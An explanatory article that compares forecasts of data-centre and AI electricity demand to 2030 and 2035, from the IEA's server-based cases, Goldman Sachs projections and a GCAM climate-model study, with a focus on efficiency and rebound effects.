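Efficiency affects the two kinds of forecast differently. If a software improvement halves the computing needed for every task, projected electricity demand halves in a forecast based on AI use, unless the forecaster also expects people to use AI more. It stays the same in a forecast based on servers, unless the forecaster expects companies to buy fewer of them.

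### Counting servers

The IEA counts servers, using an approach that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed. Its model starts with market researchers' figures for server shipments, adds storage and network equipment, and estimates how much of this equipment is in operation each year. For each server,

Average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation here is the share of a server's computing capacity in use. A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 kilowatts at full load averages 6 kilowatts at 50 percent utilisation. At a PUE of 1.2, it adds 7.2 kilowatts to the site's load, or about 63 megawatt-hours a year.

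Like the supply view, this formula does not account for how much work a server does. Faster chips and better algorithms affect the forecast only if they change how many servers the market researchers expect companies to buy. Those researchers presumably allow for better software and cheaper AI, so their projections already include some rebound, but nobody can tell how much.

PUE is a direct input to the IEA's central projection. The world average falls from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, which saves about 65 TWh that year. The IEA notes that a site's design largely fixes its PUE, so the average improves only as new sites open and old ones close.

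Shipments are a good guide to the next few years, because companies order equipment well before they use it, but a weaker guide to the 2030s. The IEA's industry projections cover only about five years, and the agency calls its own figures for 2035 exploratory.

Projected demand also depends on how much of their installed capacity data centres use, which averages 48 to 50 percent in all four of the IEA's cases. If they used 60 percent in 2030, the central projection would rise from 945 to about 1,180 TWh, more than in any of the four cases.

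### The IEA's four cases

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | current trends in AI, investment and supply | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-Off | faster adoption, with bottlenecks easing | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High Efficiency | same demand for services as Base, but greater efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | slower adoption, less investment and more local obstacles | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

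In the IEA's Base Case, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres use around 465 TWh of that, three times as much as in 2025. Their use grows by an average of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing at 50 percent a year, these sites alone would use nearly 1,180 TWh in 2030.

In the Lift-Off Case of the 2025 edition, the IEA projected that electricity use would roughly triple between 2024 and 2030. It now projects about 2.4-fold growth, because shortages of chips and electrical equipment make tripling less likely. The IEA sees more room for surprises after 2030, when those shortages should ease.

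The agency has since raised its central projection. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable. That is 6 percent above April's Base Case and almost equal to the Lift-Off Case. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the growth, compared with two thirds in the April projection.

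### What the High Efficiency Case can show

Electricity use in the High Efficiency Case is 77 TWh (8 percent) below the Base Case in 2030 and 180 TWh (15 percent) below it in 2035. The IEA assumes that companies choose smaller models where these are good enough, that models improve, and that some work may move to users' own devices. It also assumes that demand for AI and other digital services is the same as in the Base Case. This excludes any rebound, in which more efficient services, which would normally be cheaper, are used more.

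The gap is therefore what these measures would save if nobody responded to lower costs, so it isn't evidence that rebound is small. A rebound of 50 percent would reduce the 2030 saving from 77 TWh to about 39 TWh, and a rebound of 150 percent would turn it into an increase of about 39 TWh. The gap also leaves out the large efficiency gains already included in the Base Case.

A large rebound would combine the efficiency of the High Efficiency Case with demand closer to that of the Lift-Off Case. The IEA has no such case, but reducing the Lift-Off figures by the High Efficiency Case's percentage savings gives a rough estimate. Electricity use would be about 930 TWh in 2030, slightly below the Base Case, and 1,390 TWh in 2035, well above it. If efficiency had caused all the extra demand, the rebound would be roughly 75 percent in 2030 and 210 percent in 2035.

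The breakdown by type of data centre is surprising.

| Electricity use in 2030 | Base | High Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 378 TWh | 390 TWh |
| Colocation and service providers | 355 TWh | 371 TWh |
| Sites run by individual companies | 213 TWh | 107 TWh |

All of the net saving comes from companies' own sites, while the larger commercial sites use slightly more electricity than in the Base Case. Lower overhead accounts for a little over half of the total saving. Much of that reduction comes from the shift from company sites to larger ones, because the average company site has a PUE of about 1.7 in 2030, compared with 1.1 at hyperscale sites.

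The case thus resembles the 2010s, when much of the saving came from moving work out of companies' server rooms. Mytton argues that operators have already made that move. But company sites still used 115 TWh in 2025, almost a quarter of the total, according to the IEA, so more savings may remain than Mytton suggests. Leading AI developers can contribute little to this saving because they already use large, efficient sites.

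Some of the reduction may also not be a real saving, because the IEA's model counts only data centres, and work that moves to a phone or laptop still uses electricity.

### Counting services

Forecasts based on AI use depend heavily on the assumed efficiency trend. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) projects a 24-fold increase in token use by 2030. If energy per token falls tenfold over the same period, the electricity used to process those tokens rises 2.4-fold. If it falls 50-fold, electricity use drops by about half. Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy use for a typical prompt in one year, so neither assumption is unreasonable. Wrong assumptions about efficiency also spoiled forecasts in the 2010s.

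This method makes rebound easier to see, because the forecaster has to state how demand responds to price. But the response is easy to count twice, because a projection of 24-fold growth probably already includes some of the use that cheaper tokens will attract. Goldman also expects falling costs to improve cloud companies' profit margins, which would reduce the rebound. A demand forecast also does not show whether companies can get enough chips and power to meet that demand.

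### AI in a climate model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, use this second method to look as far ahead as 2050. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy, energy, land use and emissions, and ran it for the United States. Their central equation is

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where E is electricity use in year t, S is the number of calculations and γ (gamma) is the energy per calculation, including cooling and other overhead. GCAM works out S from incomes and prices. The income elasticity is the percentage rise in demand when income rises by one percent.

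| Input | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per calculation | constant | *Rapid*: performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, then levels off; *Slow*: performance grows by roughly 180 percent per decade |
| Price elasticity | 0.7 | 0.2 and 1.2 |
| Income elasticity | 2.5 | 1.6 and 3.5 |

In Kim and colleagues' baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. The 2030 figure is close to the IEA's 426 TWh for all US data centres, but the match is not independent confirmation, because they anchored the baseline to existing estimates. They also doubled the energy per calculation they had found in the literature to match observed electricity use.

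Price effects aside, electricity use falls when efficiency improves faster than demand for computing grows. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the income elasticity of demand is 2.5, demand grows by about 5 percent a year, and efficiency has to improve faster than that to reduce electricity use. With an elasticity of 3.5, efficiency has to improve by more than 7 percent a year.

In the *Rapid* scenario, performance improves by about 34 percent a year, so efficiency gains easily outpace growth in demand at first. The gains end after 2035, and from then on any growth in computing raises electricity use. In the *Slow* scenario, efficiency keeps improving, but so gradually that demand can outpace it earlier and at a lower income elasticity. Kim and colleagues find that the choice between these paths, which differ in both how fast and how long efficiency improves, can shift the point at which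 demand outpaces efficiency by decades.

Electricity use in the *Rapid* scenario is so low that Kim and colleagues call it implausible and treat the scenario as a stress test. Yet its efficiency gain of 34 percent a year is ordinary for AI hardware. The weaker assumption is probably that demand is tied to income, which may suit a mature technology but doesn't describe the present boom. Electricity use in the baseline grows by about 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, and since efficiency is constant, computing grows at the same rate. Judging by Epoch AI's chip data, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year.

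#### Why price hardly matters in the model

In Kim and colleagues' model, changing the price elasticity shifts electricity use by no more than 5 percent in either direction. They chose the elasticities from research into internet services and Bitcoin rather than measuring how customers behave. They also kept energy per calculation constant in the test, so efficiency never made AI cheaper. A price change of only 4 percent would change demand by about 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.2 and by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 1.2.

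Efficiency lowers the cost of electricity in the *Rapid* and *Slow* scenarios, but electricity is only part of the cost of computing. To check their results, Kim and colleagues also set other costs at two to four times the cost of energy, so energy is a fifth to a third of the total. Even with a price elasticity of 1.2, slightly above the 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues measured for individual sellers, the rebound from a small efficiency gain would then be at most 40 percent. For lower prices to cause backfire, the cost of chips per calculation would also have to fall, as it has in practice.

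The study concludes that price-based policies would have limited effect. This is more convincing for a tax on electricity, which is a small part of AI's costs. People might still respond to a large fall in the price of AI itself.

Income has a much larger effect. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates for comparable services that support values of only 1.6 to 2.0. Their baseline is already above that range, so the highest scenario is better read as an exploration of very fast adoption than as a likely outcome.

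### Goldman Sachs's higher forecast

Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of data centres' power demand in 2030 at least twice in 2026. In March, *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) forecast that demand would grow 220 percent from 2023 to 2030, up from an earlier forecast of 175 percent. In September, according to 金融界's *算力狂飙下的能源悖论？* (2026), the bank raised its forecast for growth between 2025 and 2030 from 117 to 170 percent, and its forecast for US demand from 83 to 108 GW.

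The September figure looks lower than the March one only because it is measured from a later year. If the earlier 117 percent was the March forecast measured from 2025, the new forecast implies growth of about 300 percent from 2023. Growth of 170 percent from the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 would give about 1,310 TWh in 2030, 39 percent more than the IEA's Base Case.

Goldman Sachs treats efficiency as one of several influences on demand. Its analyst Brian Singer says that chips and models are becoming more efficient, but that cheaper computing makes more uses worthwhile. He says growth in tokens, agents and technology companies' budgets has more than offset the savings. His argument implies a large rebound, but he doesn't measure it. In another Goldman report, customers' response to more efficient chips could raise or lower demand.

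Alongside the September forecast, Goldman also raised its estimates of investment by the largest cloud companies, from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion in 2027 and from $1.5 trillion to $2.1 trillion in 2029.

An investment model by Goldman Sachs shows how such budgets translate into power. For every year from 2026 to 2031, it assumes chips like Nvidia's VR200, a Rubin chip that draws 3,000 watts and costs $80,500, including its share of the server. The $494 billion allotted to computing in 2026 would buy about 6.1 million of these chips, which would need 18 GW before cooling. In 2031, $1,127 billion would buy 14 million, which would need 42 GW.

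This calculation depends on the price of a chip per watt it draws, about $27 here, and not on how much computing the chip does per joule. If future chips cost twice as much per watt, the same budget would add half as much power demand.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) starts from buildings instead, and forecasts a rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. The American Public Power Association reports that this assumes about 95 GW of capacity at the end of 2027, with 70 percent of it in use. At the IEA's rate of roughly 50 percent for US data centres, the same capacity would draw about 47 GW. The two organisations may define capacity differently, but the forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of use.

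Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports that Goldman thinks another 52 GW of US capacity could come online in 2028. This would bring demand to about 103 GW when added to the 95 GW and used at the same 70 percent, which is almost the September forecast for 2030. That timing is doubtful because of delays. In May, Goldman expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

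The 108 GW is also hard to convert into yearly electricity use. If it is a constant load, it equals about 946 TWh, more than twice the IEA's projection for the United States. If it is capacity used at the IEA's rate, it equals only about 460 TWh. Goldman expects on-site gas plants generating a little over 20 GW to meet about a fifth of demand, which suggests that the 108 GW is actual load. But 946 TWh would be over 70 percent of the 1,310 TWh world total calculated above, whereas the US share in the IEA's Base Case is 45 percent. Goldman may therefore start from a higher world total than the IEA, or the 108 GW may be peak demand.

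### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Method | Efficiency | Rebound | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case | server shipments | PUE falls to 1.29; better chips and software count through shipments | included to an unknown extent | world 945 TWh, US 426 TWh |
| IEA, High Efficiency Case | server shipments | smaller and better models, lower PUE | excluded | world 868 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 | central projection under stated policies | further gains expected | no separate estimate | world 1,000 TWh |
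| Smith and colleagues, main projection | server shipments | better chips, PUE nearly constant at AI sites | included to an unknown extent | US 649 TWh |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | outlook based on several factors, including chip and model productivity | new uses outweigh the gains | large, by Singer's argument | world up 170 percent on 2025, US 108 GW |
| Kim and colleagues, baseline | demand for computing × energy per calculation | none | none, because efficiency is constant | US about 420 TWh |

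The IEA's Base Case and Kim and colleagues' GCAM baseline project almost the same electricity use for US data centres in 2030, about 420 TWh, although the IEA assumes continued efficiency gains and Kim and colleagues assume none. If data centres do use that much, the total will be consistent with both assumptions, so the amount of computing they do with it will be better evidence of which was right.

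Data centre forecasts also leave out AI's effects on the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand, including fuels as well as electricity, by the equivalent of about 1,700 to 5,300 TWh in 2035. Even the lower figure exceeds data centre demand that year in the Base Case. Known uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could save about 3,900 TWh if companies adopted them widely. The IEA considers both estimates too uncertain to include in its main scenarios.
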